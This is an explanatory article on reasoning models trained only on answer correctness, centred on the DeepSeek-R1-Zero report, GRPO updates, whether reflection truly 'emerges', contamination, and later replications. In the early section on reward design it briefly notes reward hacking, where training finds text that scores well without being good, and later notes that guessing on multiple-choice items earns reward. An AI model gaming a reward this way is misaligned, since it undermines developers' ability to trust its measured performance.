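# Reasoning models trained only on whether their answers are right: what emerges, and what that shows

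## Training on correct answers alone, and five claims made about it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. Developers produce such models largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes text like the high-scoring attempts more likely. In some training runs, the score depends on the final answer and not on the reasoning, and the model gets no examples of how to reason. The best-known of these runs produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, reported that during training the model came to check its work, drop failed approaches and try others without being shown how. They described these habits as emergent. Much of the later argument is about that word, which covers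 several different claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest.

### How the training stages differ

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write, it draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Pre-training sets those probabilities. Developers start with a network whose weights are random, run trillions of tokens of text through it, and adjust the weights so that each token that actually came next becomes more probable. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to continue text. Given an exam question, it may well produce an answer, but it may also produce the next question on the exam.

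Supervised fine-tuning usually follows. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses. Some responses are worked solutions, which show the reasoning steps as well as the answer, and a model that has imitated enough of them writes steps in the same style. The text it writes before its final answer is called a chain of thought.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the training text itself. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), describes all the stages of training with one formula, in which training changes the log-probability of each token in proportion to a coefficient. During pre-training and fine-tuning, the coefficient is 1 for every token, and the text comes from outside the model. During reinforcement learning, the coefficient depends on the reward and can be negative.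 Reinforcement learning therefore strengthens or weakens things the model already writes at least occasionally, and a method of reasoning that never appears in a sample is never rewarded. But thousands of small updates change what the model writes, so a method that is out of reach early in training may be within reach later. How far this shift can go is one of the main disputes in the literature.

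Developers can score only the final answer, which is called an outcome reward, or score each step of the reasoning, which is called a process reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, describes both. An outcome reward gives every token in a response the same credit, while a process reward gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it, so credit varies along the response.

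Guo and colleagues decided against process rewards for R1-Zero for three reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Finally, a learned model that scores steps invites reward hacking, where training finds text that scores well without being any good. Their choice also helps anyone who wants to study emergence, because a check of the final answer cannot directly reward verification, whereas a step scorer could if its builders favored it.

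In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a rule, a test suite or a reference answer determines whether the model's answer is correct. Zero RL is RLVR that starts directly from a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The usual argument for skipping this fine-tuning is that human solutions are tidy. Guo and colleagues point out that these solutions often leave out reflection, where a writer questions, checks or revises what came just before, so a model that imitates them gets little practice at reflecting.

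### From Go to o1

Learning from results alone became famous in 2017, when DeepMind trained a Go program without any human games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) described a network that began with random play and improved by playing against itself with the help of a search algorithm, learning to predict good moves and the eventual winner. After three days it beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built a related loop for language. They used a handful of worked examples to prompt GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to answer thousands of questions with reasoning. They kept the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, fine-tuned the model on it, and repeated the process. On a test of common-sense questions, the resulting model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger.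 OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) credited the model's performance to large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. It reported a score of 74% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, where the earlier GPT-4o scored 12%. According to the announcement, o1 had learned to recognise its mistakes and to change approach when one was failing.

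OpenAI's announcement did not describe the reward, the training questions or the starting model, and the company kept the raw chains of thought from users. Outsiders therefore could not examine its claim. *DeepSeek-R1* mattered partly because it described the training method and came with downloadable weights.

The "Zero" in R1-Zero recalls AlphaGo Zero, but R1-Zero started from a pre-trained model. AlphaGo Zero's network began with no information about Go, so its later play came from the rules, the search and self-play. This worked because even random play finishes a game of Go and produces a winner. A blank language model emitting random tokens would almost never produce the correct answer to a competition problem, so training that rewards only correct answers would have nothing to reward. The method needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. Pre-training provides one, using text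 that includes many examples of people solving problems, noticing errors and starting over.

Guo and colleagues' base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code, and they infer that this text contained a significant amount of reasoning. Some of the web pages had answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek states that it did not add such material on purpose. Guo and colleagues say this exposure lets the base model produce "plausible solution candidates", and that reinforcement learning then picks out and improves the good ones. R1-Zero's habit of writing "wait" and going back a step could therefore come from reinforcement learning or from the pretraining text, whereas an opening that no human taught AlphaGo Zero clearly comes from its training.

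(DeepSeek tried an AlphaGo-style tree search too, and gave it up. The possible continuations of a text vastly outnumber those of a board position, and a model that could reliably score half-finished answers proved hard to train.)

### One update, step by step

R1-Zero's developers trained a base model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, had applied it to a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

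At the start of each training step, the model writes a group of complete responses, called rollouts, to each question. R1-Zero wrote 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or 512 per step. A program then scores each rollout. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with a reference answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Next comes the advantage, a measure of how much better or worse a rollout did than the rest of its group:

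$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for rollout $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25. Wang and colleagues' formula for the standard deviation divides by 16, not 15, which gives √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The positive and negative totals balance, since 4 × 1.73 and 12 × 0.58 both come to about 6.9.

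Comparing rollouts within a group keeps the question's difficulty from affecting the score. An older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), does this with a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, that predicts from a partial response how well the full response will turn out. Guo and colleagues note that this prediction gets harder when the model writes long responses and often revises them along the way, because it may later abandon what it wrote at the start.

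Finally the procedure adjusts the weights. Every token in a rollout carries that rollout's advantage: tokens in the four correct rollouts become somewhat more probable in their contexts, and tokens in the twelve wrong ones somewhat less. In full, the quantity that GRPO maximises for each rollout is

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

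The ratio $\rho_i$ divides the probability of the text under the current weights by its probability under the weights that produced it. It starts at 1 and drifts because DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and used them in 16 batches, so the weights had already changed by the time it used the later batches. Once a good rollout has become more probable by the factor $1+\varepsilon$, the clip removes any gain from increasing its probability further. The last term penalises distance from a reference model, an earlier copy of the model in training. For R1-Zero this penalty was small ($\beta$ = 0.001), and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps. The version in *DeepSeekMath* also divides by the length of the rollout, which is relevant to how long responses grow.

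Every token in a rollout gets the same credit, whether or not it helped. If a correct rollout contains a wrong step, a second error that happens to cancel it, and a remark such as "let me check that", all three get +1.73. Over many groups, the credit for text that makes no difference should average out to roughly zero, because such text appears in failures about as often as in successes, but the averaging is noisy. The same weights also produce every token, so an update that strengthens one careful way of writing can strengthen other habits that appeared with it in the pre-training text.

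The size of the push depends on how many rollouts succeed:

| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

In the rows for 0 and 16, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. A group with no correct rollouts therefore carries no information about correctness, however close some of the attempts came. Wang and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of GRPO, and later variants drop such questions from the batch. Zelikman and colleagues' 2022 method had the same limitation, because their training loop could not use problems the model failed. They got around it by showing the model the correct answer and having it write reasoning that led there, which zero RL does not do.

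If a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, the chance that a group of 16 tries contains at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. Roughly six groups in seven therefore provide no training signal about correctness. At one success in 1,000 tries, the chance falls to 1.6%. Larger groups help. With the 64 rollouts per question that *DeepSeekMath* used, 15% becomes 47%. Progress on easier problems also helps, because it can raise the success rate on harder ones. When a rare success occurs, it gets the largest push in the table. A reward for correctness is therefore good at making occasional successes frequent, but it can't directly raise a success rate of zero.

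### What else goes into the run

At least five things besides the reward shape the result, although the phrase "outcome rewards alone" suggests otherwise. All of them appear in DeepSeek's own description.

Whether this training works depends partly on the base model. Guo and colleagues first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and both fell into repetition as their responses grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve, and Guo and colleagues conclude that capacity matters. Size can't be the only factor, though. They also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba specialised in mathematics, and it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for its instruction-tuned version. The two 7-billion-parameter models behaved quite differently under similar training, and an obvious possible cause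 is the difference in their pretraining data.

People also chose the questions. DeepSeek's set included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. It left out mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily check whether one is correct. The multiple-choice questions have four to eight options, so a model can earn reward by guessing. Sixteen blind guesses at a four-option question would produce four correct answers on average, as in the worked example, and GRPO would credit whatever reasoning came before each lucky guess with the same +1.73.

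The prompt template presents each question as part of a conversation in which an assistant first thinks about the reasoning process and then gives the answer, with tags around each part. It doesn't mention checking or backtracking, and DeepSeek deliberately kept it simple to see what would develop. But it does require a chain of thought, so the model did not have to discover that writing one is useful.

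A format reward reinforces the template by giving the model credit for putting its reasoning inside the proper tags. The introduction to *DeepSeek-R1* describes the reward as based solely on correctness, but the section on reward design adds the format reward to the accuracy reward with equal weight. The difference is minor for most purposes, but it means that a group with no correct answers can still train the model if some of its rollouts use the tags correctly and others don't.

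The length limit is the last of the five. R1-Zero's rollouts were limited to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and to 65,536 after that. Guo and colleagues report that both accuracy and response length jumped when the limit rose. *DeepSeekMath* capped responses at 1,024 tokens, which leaves a model little room to reconsider anything.

### Five claims in one word

*DeepSeek-R1* offers two descriptions of its own result. Its abstract speaks of reasoning patterns that develop through "pure reinforcement learning", without human-labelled examples. Its conclusion remarks that "pre-trained checkpoints inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", which places much of the achievement earlier. The two fit together, but only if "emerge" doesn't have to do all the work. Someone who writes that reflection emerged from outcome rewards may be claiming any of the following:

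1. The developers supplied no worked solutions in the reinforcement learning stage. The training recipe settles this.
2. The behaviour was absent or rare before that stage. To find out, one samples from the base model and counts.
3. The correctness reward caused the behaviour. This needs a comparison run in which the reward is different and everything else stays the same.
4. The behaviour improves the answers. Here the test is to remove or alter the reflective passages and see whether accuracy changes.
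5. The model can now solve problems that its base model could not. This calls for many attempts by both models at the same problems, usually summarised as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct.

A hypothetical case shows how claim 1 can be true while claim 2 is false. Suppose a developer runs zero RL on school equations, and afterwards the model ends nine in ten responses by substituting its solution back into the equation to check it. Claim 1 is true because the training used no worked solutions. But if the base model, given the same prompt, already did this in eight in ten responses, claim 2 is false because training only maintained an existing behavior.

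Suppose instead that the base model checked in one response out of a hundred, which makes claim 2 true. The developer repeats the run with only the format reward, and checking becomes just as common. Claim 3 is then false, because something other than the reward for correct answers changed the model.

Now suppose that checking becomes more common only when training rewards correct answers, so claim 3 holds. The developer cuts off each response just before the check and finds the same share of correct answers, because the model never changes its answer after checking. Claim 4 therefore fails, since the reward has made checking more common but checking doesn't improve accuracy. This can happen when responses that include a check also tend to have tidier algebra, and the algebra accounts for the improvement.

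Suppose instead that the checks do catch slips, and accuracy on a single attempt rises from 40% to 70%. Claim 4 is then true. But if the developer draws a hundred responses per problem from the base model and finds at least one correct solution to every problem the trained model can solve, claim 5 is false. Researchers call this sharpening, meaning that the trained model more often produces solutions that the base model already produced occasionally. The contrasting term is discovery, which means that training enables a model to solve problems or use strategies that were out of its base model's practical reach.

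The claims can fail in other combinations too. If a model made real discoveries through better algebra while its reflective passages contributed nothing, claim 5 would be true and claim 4 false.

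## The DeepSeek-R1-Zero report

Almost everything known about how R1-Zero developed comes from one training run, described by the people who carried it out. DeepSeek released its first account in January 2025 and published a much longer revision, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in Nature that September. Several details that affect how to interpret the result appear only in the revision.

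### The run and its scores

The starting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it for 10,400 steps, weighting the accuracy and format rewards equally. At 512 rollouts per step, the run produced about 5.3 million scored responses. It used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for roughly 198 hours. Guo and colleagues estimate the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding the cost of the base model.

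The main test was the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guesses are almost never right. R1-Zero's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end, or from about 5 problems to about 23. DeepSeek also tried majority voting, where the model answers each problem 64 times and the most common final answer counts. This helps when the wrong answers vary, because the right answers are all the same. With voting, R1-Zero scored 86.7%, or 26 problems.

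In January 2025 DeepSeek had reported 71.0% for a single attempt, and many discussions of R1-Zero still use that number. Only some of the scores changed between the two versions:

| Test | January 2025 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single attempt | 71.0% | 77.9% |
| AIME 2024, majority of 64 | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3% | 75.8% |
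| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1444 | 1444 |

Guo and colleagues don't explain the difference where they give the new score. The January description of R1-Zero gave no length limit and no step count more specific than "thousands", so the higher figure may come from a later point in the same run, after DeepSeek had allowed longer responses. But a later checkpoint would probably have changed the other scores too, at least slightly, and four of the six are identical. DeepSeek may have rerun some of the tests and kept the earlier results for the others. Either way, the rise during training is far larger than the discrepancy.

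The starting point also affects how impressive the rise looks. The 15.6% came from a base model with no practice at answering questions in this format. DeepSeek-V3, the assistant that DeepSeek built from the same base with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, scored 39.2%. Even the base model did better than GPT-4o, which got 9.3% in DeepSeek's comparison. On MATH, a benchmark of school-competition problems in five levels of difficulty, the model's score rose from about 55% to about 90% on the hardest level and from about 78% to 95% on level 4. Scores on the three easiest levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there. So training made the model much more reliable, but it could already solve more than half of the hardest problems in that set at the start.

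### Counting reflective words

Guo and colleagues counted words that signal reflection to see whether the model began to check its work, which test scores can't show. Three human experts each proposed words, and the merged list had ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". By the end of training, the model used these words five to seven times as often as at the start. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues take the overall increase as a sign that reinforcement learning plays a key role in producing long reasoning, and the late rise of "wait" as a sign that the model learns different kinds of reflection at different stages.

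Responses also grew during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands according to the January version, which complicates the first of these numbers. Guo and colleagues call their measure a frequency, but they describe a count of words and mention no adjustment for length. If the average response grew tenfold, which the stated range allows, a sixfold rise in the count would mean that reflective words had become rarer per thousand tokens. The raw count still has some value, since a model that reconsiders six times per problem is doing something different from one that reconsiders once. But it can't show whether the model became more inclined to reflect or just wrote more of everything.

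Some words on the list can appear when the model isn't checking its work. "But" and "however" are common in any argument, and "evaluate" is also used for computing an integral. All ten words are English, and R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-response, so a change in its mix of languages would also change the count. Guo and colleagues did not report having people read a sample of responses to see how often the words marked a real check.

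The increase in "wait" is better evidence. The word went from nearly absent to common, which longer responses alone can't plausibly explain, so the model's way of writing did change. It is less clear whether its way of solving problems also changed, because the model could have started using "wait" where it used "however" before.

Both measurements are also evidence about whether the model reflected before reinforcement learning. The count rose five- to sevenfold, so the model must already have been using words from the list in the first steps. Other researchers later found reflective passages in samples from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

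### The "aha moment"

The best-known evidence is a single excerpt from an intermediate version of the model. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x, \qquad a>1.$$

R1-Zero squares both sides, isolates the remaining root, and squares again to get $x^4-2ax^2-x+(a^2-a)=0$. After a gap in the printed text, it writes "wait" three times, describes this as an aha moment, and begins a step-by-step recheck of whether the sum is right. It returns to the original equation and starts squaring again, but the excerpt ends before it reaches an answer.

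Going back was reasonable. The quartic is correct, but squaring introduced false solutions. Its four roots add up to zero because it has no $x^3$ term, so a careless solver would answer 0. The quartic factors into $(x^2+x+1-a)(x^2-x-a)$, and a good check would show that only one root satisfies the original equation, so the correct sum is $(\sqrt{4a-3}-1)/2$.

The excerpt shows that R1-Zero could write this kind of text partway through training, although nobody had given it worked solutions in the reinforcement learning stage. It doesn't show that the model found an error in its first attempt. The visible part of the second attempt repeats the opening of the first, and the printed text doesn't identify an error. One example also doesn't show how common such passages were, or whether responses that contained them were right more often.

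In January 2025 Guo and colleagues concluded that developers need not teach a model how to solve a problem because, given the right incentives, it "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". They wrote that reflection and the exploration of alternatives came from the model's interaction with its training environment and were not programmed. In the revised version, they put more weight on the starting model, writing that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power unlocked potential that pre-training had supplied. They also write that verification and reflection "appeared to emerge organically".

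The later position is easier to defend and fits the evidence well. Nobody told R1-Zero to reconsider its work, but it came to do so in longer, more successful responses. These facts still leave room to doubt that the reward for correct answers produced the reflection.

### A change made by hand

One reason for doubt is that DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200. Guo and colleagues attribute a jump in accuracy and response length to that change, and they report in the appendix that "wait" spiked after step 8,000. They don't connect the two, so this is an inference from the close timing, but the developers' decision to raise the limit may have contributed to the late rise in "wait".

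This could happen in two ways. The first is through training. A response that hits the cap before reaching an answer gets no accuracy reward, so a cap discourages the longest responses, including those that are long because they keep returning to earlier steps. Doubling the cap removes that penalty for responses between 32,768 and 65,536 tokens, and later updates can then strengthen the habits found in long, successful responses. The second way requires no learning. If some responses had been hitting the old cap, the model would write longer ones as soon as the cap rose, even with unchanged weights, and the extra text would contain more words of every kind, including "wait".

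The change in the limit can't explain everything, because reflective words as a group had been increasing gradually since early in training, and the model occasionally used "wait" thousands of steps before the change. If the spike began at exactly step 8,000, it came 200 steps before the change, but "after step 8000" looks like a round number taken from a graph. The evidence would be much clearer if DeepSeek had also kept training a copy of the model under the old limit and compared the two.

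The coincidence is also hard to reconcile with another sentence in the revised version, where Guo and colleagues describe the growth in thinking time as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation". That description may fit the first 8,200 steps, when the limit stayed the same, but it doesn't fit the jump, which they attribute to the new limit.

The wider problem is that DeepSeek reported only one R1-Zero run and no control. A second run from the same base would help show whether "wait" always appears late in training, and a run that rewarded only the format would show how much of the reflection depends on rewarding correct answers. A company of DeepSeek's size could afford such runs, at roughly $200,000 each, but its aim was to build a strong model, and the first run had done that. The report therefore shows that reflection increased during reinforcement learning on correct answers, but readers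 need other people's experiments to find out how much of the increase the reward caused.

### What the base model had read

The pre-training data is the other source of doubt. According to Guo and colleagues, DeepSeek trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data, meaning text that a model generates for training. But they acknowledge that the base model may have learned from stronger models indirectly, because some of those pages contain many answers by OpenAI's models. The data also contains written reasoning, so only the reinforcement learning stage of R1-Zero's training was free of demonstrations.

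This admission bears on an accusation from early 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* cites media reports that people at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. The dates partly support this, at least for R1-Zero's tendency to go back and correct itself. DeepSeek puts the base model's knowledge cutoff at July 2024. OpenAI didn't announce o1 until September, and it hid the model's raw chains of thought. If the cutoff is right, the OpenAI answers in the pre-training data came from earlier models, which had not gone through o1's training. V3-Base could have learned from those answers to lay out a solution neatly, but they are a less likely source of long passages of self-correction than forum posts by people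 thinking aloud.

Outsiders can't check any of this directly, because DeepSeek has not released the data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* cites the statement about web pages and e-books alongside another DeepSeek text that describes obtaining proprietary datasets from third parties under signed agreements. The two statements may be compatible, since a company policy needn't apply to every model and a licensed dataset could consist of e-books. But the second makes it hard to take the word "exclusively" in the first at face value.

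A narrower concern is contamination, where a model's training data includes the test questions or their solutions. DeepSeek removed any training text that shared ten consecutive words or tokens with an evaluation question or reference solution. In mathematics alone, this removed about six million pre-training texts. The mathematics questions for reinforcement learning came only from competitions held before 2023 and went through the same filter. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the filter misses paraphrases, and that benchmarks released before 2024 may therefore be contaminated.

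The 2024 AIME falls just outside that warning, but it may be contaminated too. The competition took place early in 2024, months before the July cutoff, and people post solutions and discuss the problems online within days. A reworded solution could have passed the filter. This wouldn't alone explain the rise from 15.6%, because the base model had already been trained on the same pages when it got that score. But it could have contributed if reinforcement learning made the model better at retrieving solutions it had partly memorised.

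DeepSeek's result on the 2024 China National High School Mathematics Olympiad is more reassuring. The contest came after the cutoff, and R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, higher than on the AIME. Neither the pre-training text nor the pre-2023 training questions could have included those problems, although both may have included older ones like them. Memory is therefore unlikely to account for most of what R1-Zero can do. DeepSeek's main comparison has no score for V3-Base on the same contest, so it doesn't show how much of the 88.1% came from reinforcement learning.

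### R1-Zero and R1 are different models

R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek developed DeepSeek-R1 through a longer training process that, unlike R1-Zero's, included worked solutions. Most people who have used a DeepSeek reasoning model have used R1 rather than R1-Zero.

DeepSeek began by collecting thousands of examples of long reasoning, which it called cold-start data. R1-Zero generated several attempts at each of a large set of questions, and DeepSeek kept those that were readable and ended in a correct answer. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more, using these as a guide, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on the collection and applied reinforcement learning much like R1-Zero's, with an additional reward for staying in one language. The resulting model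 wrote a much larger set of solutions to reasoning tasks, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 of them. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base again on the combined set. A last round of reinforcement learning added learned reward models that scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage:

| | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first RL | After second fine-tuning | Final R1 |
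|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Chinese olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |

On the AIME, R1's full training pipeline scored only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero, a difference of less than one problem. On the Chinese olympiad, R1 never matched R1-Zero. The extra stages did improve programming and the model's ability to do what users ask. Strong results in mathematics therefore didn't require the worked solutions, which supports DeepSeek's case for zero RL.

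In the second column, fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, with no reinforcement learning on that copy of the model, took V3-Base from 15.6% to 59.0% on the AIME. (The two tests may have used different prompts, so the gap is approximate.) That is a very large gain from so few examples, though Guo and colleagues present 59.0% as a loss relative to R1-Zero, which they attribute to the small dataset. A few thousand examples can't teach much new mathematics, so most of the knowledge needed for the 59.0% must have been in V3-Base already. However, the examples came largely from R1-Zero, so reinforcement learning had already found a style of reasoning worth imitating.

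R1's writing style was also partly a design decision. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek chose the first person because users find it more engaging, and preferred cold-start examples that included reflection and verification. Guo and colleagues warn that the vivid style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and write that it mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" rather than human-like intelligence. Because R1 was trained on edited examples of reflection, a transcript in which it stops, expresses doubt and starts again is poor evidence that such behaviour arises from a reward for correct answers.

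Accounts of the work often lose this distinction. Scientific American says "pure reinforcement learning" created R1 and contrasts this with teaching from human-selected examples, which is true only of R1-Zero. Nature Asia's Japanese press summary mentions that R1 had an additional stage under human supervision, but also says R1 developed its reasoning through reinforcement learning instead of human examples. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* makes the opposite error, saying that V3-Base had already had traditional supervised training. The confusion is understandable, because DeepSeek's own background section describes the pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of "DeepSeek V3" in one sentence. The last two stages turned V3-Base into the assistant, DeepSeek-V3, and R1-Zero started from V3-Base.

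The survey by Wang and colleagues distinguishes the two models and gives R1-Zero's starting point correctly, but it wrongly describes the second fine-tuning as continuing from the model that had just finished reinforcement learning, when DeepSeek went back to V3-Base. The distinction between the models matters for the central question of *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), which is whether reasoning can emerge without supervision specific to reasoning tasks. R1's developers supplied such supervision, so of the two models only R1-Zero can be used to answer the question, and only if one sets aside whatever supervision the web provided.

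### Review at Nature

R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek responded to the referees by toning down its human-like descriptions of the model and clarifying technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety. Referees also pressed for more about contamination, according to a post on the forum cdmHUB. The revised version contains much of what a sceptic needs: it describes the filter and its limits, discloses the OpenAI answers in the pre-training data, and gives the step at which the length limit changed. The revision added no control run, and the argument about disclosure continued after review. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an essay on Springer Nature's community site, introduces a later commentary whose author questions whether the study meets the standards of a scientific publication.

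Two of the referees have spoken publicly, with different emphases. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, praised DeepSeek for opening its method to scrutiny but told Science News that people read too much into the model's output. His main objection is that the reward goes to every token in a successful response, including dead ends, so he finds it strange to train on outcomes alone and "delude yourself that it learned something about the process".

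He is right about any single response, but across many responses training can still favour habits that prevent errors. His objection does establish that the reward making some text more common doesn't show that the text helps.

Kambhampati also describes training as taking an answer the base model can already guess and moving it to the top of the model's list, which is close to DeepSeek's own account. He goes further in arguing that a fixed benchmark can never distinguish reasoning from memory, since a model may have seen the answers. This is a legitimate worry for the AIME, but much less of one for a contest held after the training data cutoff.

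Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's examples. But he was persuaded that DeepSeek hadn't needed them, because other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method suggested that reinforcement learning alone can produce very high performance.

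## Later training runs on other base models

DeepSeek released R1-Zero's weights but not its training code or questions, so nobody outside the company could rerun the experiment. Other groups tried the same kind of training on smaller base models that anyone can download. Accuracy rose in nearly all of their runs, but reflection rose in only some, and the size of the increase depended heavily on the starting model.

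One of the first attempts was TinyZero, which Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released in January 2025. They trained small base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A program checked each equation and rewarded correct ones. Pan and colleagues reported that a model with 3 billion parameters learned to search through combinations and check its own results, using less than $30 of computing. But Countdown is unusually likely to produce this behaviour, because a player tries a combination, compares the result with the target and tries again. A model that plays well in writing will almost inevitably produce text that looks like checking and backtracking, but it might not do so in algebra.

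### Ten base models, one recipe

Most early replications used Qwen2.5 models. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued that these models make a poor test because they follow instructions and reflect on their work before any reinforcement learning. The team therefore ran zero RL on ten base models with the same training settings. Six were Qwen2.5 models, and the others were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and two models from the French company Mistral. Each run used about 8,000 problems from MATH and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no reward for format.

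Zeng and colleagues also measured reflection more carefully than DeepSeek had. They used GPT-4o to identify four behaviours in responses to olympiad problems: verification, backtracking, enumeration (working through the possible cases) and setting subgoals. In their view, keywords such as "wait" track these behaviours only weakly, which is another reason to be cautious about DeepSeek's word count.

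The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests for the eight models whose behaviour they describe individually:

| Base model | Before | After | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.3% | 18.6% | Reflective behaviour stayed rare |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 22.0% | Three to four times as much verification and enumeration |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% | 29.2% | Three to four times as much verification and enumeration |
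| Mistral-24B | 27.6% | 49.6% | Verification and backtracking rose from near 0% to about 50% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1% | 20.9% | Mainly more subgoals |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5% | 36.1% | Mainly more subgoals |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% | 55.2% | Very little |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% | 61.9% | Very little |

The two larger Qwen models in the table gained about 15 points each while reflecting about as often as before. Since they already reflected before this training, it can't show where reflection comes from. Zeng and colleagues attribute the improvement to slightly longer thinking.

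The base Mistral-24B model hardly ever checked its work under these conditions, but the trained model did so in about half of its responses. In one example, it substitutes a solution back into the original expression and, when that fails, tries another possibility. This is the best evidence from the 2025 replications that reflection can go from rare to common in a run that rewards only correct answers. Zeng and colleagues didn't do a matching run with a different reward, which would have made the evidence stronger. They also found that the trained model beat the base model by 13 to 30 points when both had up to 128 attempts at each problem, and they take this as a sign that training did more than reorder the base model's existing answers.

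Base models often lose marks because they ignore instructions or fail to stop writing, and some of the gains in the table come from fixing this. DeepSeek-Math-7B rose from 19.4% to 39.6% on a 500-problem sample of MATH. But *DeepSeekMath* had reported 36.2% on the full test for the same base model, with a few worked examples in the prompt. Compared with that score, the improvement on competition problems is small.

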